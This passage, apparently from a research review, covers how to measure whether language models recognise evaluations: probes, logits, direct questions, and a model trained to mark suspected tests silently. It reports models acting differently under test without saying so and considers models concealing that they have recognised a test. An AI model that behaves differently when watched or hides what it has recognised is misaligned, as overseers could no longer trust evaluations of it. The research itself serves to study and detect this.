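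A model can also stop mentioning tests but still respond to them. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams used models trained to write Python type hints, which are optional annotations, more often in tests than in real use. They resampled the models' reasoning until no detectable mention of testing remained. One model still used type hints 7.0 points more often in tests, and a smaller one used them 65.3 points more often.

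How often a model mentions a test unprompted and how often it identifies one when asked can change in opposite directions. In the institute's simulations, the pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned first, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. Yet it was as good or slightly better at identifying evaluations when asked. In later tests by the institute, the share of evaluations identified on request rose from 12.5% for Opus 4.5 to 45.5% for Opus 4.6, while unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Part of the rise could come from Opus 4.6 being more ready to answer "evaluation", which could only be checked by measuring how often each model gives that answer about real use. GPT-5 never mentioned a test in the institute's simulations, but Souly and colleagues couldn't see its reasoning.

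Besides reading a model's remarks or probing its activations, researchers can look for signs of suspicion in its logits. In *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, Aranguri calculated the probability that a model would write "The user might be testing" at each sentence break in its reasoning. With Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, the highest probability in a single run separated safety-test prompts from real conversations with an AUC of 0.79. Counting remarks reached only 0.75, even with 100 runs per prompt. As with the margin in a forced choice, the probabilities contain information that the written text leaves out. But the method depends on the model's tendency to express suspicion in words, so it may fail on a model that has learned not to.

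### When the probe fails

Most of these studies label a prompt by its source, but a model may mistake a benchmark question for an ordinary request, or a real user's strange request for a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tried to label prompts by whether the model recognised them as tests. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its reply whenever it took a prompt for an evaluation, and not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. When the system prompt stated that the conversation was not an evaluation, the sign appeared in fewer than 1% of replies on every dataset tested.

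Donnelly and colleagues then built ten linear probes on the original model and used them to predict whether the retrained model would write the sign. These are the AUCs just before the reasoning began, for the best probe and for one built from 16 contrasting pairs:

| Dataset | Best probe | Probe from 16 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.794 | 0.477 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 0.931 |
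| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.494 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.443 |
| **Median** | **0.661** | **0.485** |

The high scores on BBH mean little, because the first word of the prompt alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973. On EvalAwareBench and Triggers, both probes were close to chance. An evaluator relying on the probes would have concluded that the model did not distinguish between those prompts, although it then marked 11.7% of the EvalAwareBench prompts and 4.8% of the Triggers prompts as evaluations.

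Heidari and colleagues used the same method to build their probes, which did much better. But those probes only had to separate a benchmark from real conversations, which also differ in topic, style and length. Donnelly and colleagues calculated each AUC within one dataset, so recognising the source of a prompt couldn't raise the score.

The hidden states may still contain the information despite these results. Retraining may have changed how the model represents evaluations, so that probes built on the original version no longer fit. Another method, which translates hidden states into likely words, reached a median of 0.717.

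The section sign is also an imperfect label. It appeared in 99.7% of replies to MMLU exam questions but only 5.0% of replies to the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety test. On two sets of tasks with software tools, it appeared in at most 6.3% of replies, even when the system prompt said the model was being evaluated. The sign seems to mark exam-like questions better than evaluations in general, so some of the probes' apparent errors may be errors in the label.

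### Does the question create the suspicion?

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that asking a model whether it is being tested may make it suspect that it is. Li and colleagues use AUC partly for this reason, but acknowledge that AUC fully corrects for the effect only if the question raises all scores about equally.

Suppose that without this effect, two evaluations would score 0.5 and 0.8, and two real conversations 0.2 and 0.4. AUC would be 1. Suppose the question adds 0.3 to the score of the more ambiguous conversation, the one at 0.4, and 0.1 to the other three scores. That conversation then scores 0.7, above the lower-scoring evaluation at 0.6, and AUC falls to 0.75.

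Nayan and colleagues' results suggest that such unequal effects occur. When they added a statement about testing to the system prompt, AUC fell in 21 of 35 models and rose in 14, with changes from −0.102 to +0.077. Many of these changes are small enough to be due to chance, but AUC would not have changed if every score had shifted by the same amount.

A probe can avoid the problem because it can be applied to a new prompt without adding a question. Nguyen and colleagues built one for Llama 3.3 70B from questions about whether the model was in a test, with one copy of each question answered "Yes" and the other "No". The probe is the average difference between the hidden states at the two answers. On prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, it had an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a classifier that used only prompt length.

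With an open-weight model, an experimenter can also measure how the question affects the model's activations. A question at the end of a transcript can't change the hidden states before it, so the experimenter can compare a probe's reading at the transcript's last token with its reading just before the answer. Any added text would change the hidden state somewhat, so the experimenter should repeat the procedure with an unrelated question of similar length. If the probe's readings on real conversations become more test-like after the question about testing but not after the unrelated one, the question about testing probably created some of the suspicion.

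The earlier reading also helps because a model may work out that a transcript is a test only because someone asks. A correct answer shows that the model can tell tests apart from other transcripts when asked, but not that it had done so during the task.

### Inability, training or concealment

A model that calls an evaluation "real use" may be unable to tell the difference, may have learned from training to answer that way, or may be concealing what it has worked out, and its answer is the same in each case. Li and colleagues treat answers to the direct question as an upper limit on evaluation awareness. They reason that a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so spontaneously. This assumes that models answer honestly, which they note neither they nor earlier researchers have tested.

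If a probe correctly distinguishes tests from other prompts, inability is a less likely explanation for the model's wrong answer, but the wording of the question, a shifted threshold or training could still be the cause. Training has large effects on what models say about tests. In the model families Nayan and colleagues studied, instruction tuning raised the AUC of answers by 0.05 to 0.17. In Donnelly and colleagues' model, training cut remarks about test questions on BBH from 44.5% of replies to 11.0%, although the model still marked 63.2% of the prompts as evaluations. The training could explain this silence without the model having a motive for it.

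Gemma 2 9B's answers show how hard it is to identify concealment. The longest notice in Nayan and colleagues' experiment warned that training would modify an AI, including its values and goals, if its output was not helpful and harmless enough. With this notice, the model called test items tests 22.5 percentage points less often than with the shorter notice, but called deployment items tests only 4.5 points less often. A model might answer this way if it were trying to hide that it had recognised a test.

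A small model might also respond this way because a long passage unrelated to the item confused it. Given the same warning, Gemma 3 12B labeled more items of both kinds as tests. Replacing the warning with a neutral passage of the same length would show whether the warning's content caused the change. If it did, the experimenter would still need to determine whether the model was avoiding the answer "test" or had taken the warning as evidence about the kind of conversation it was in.
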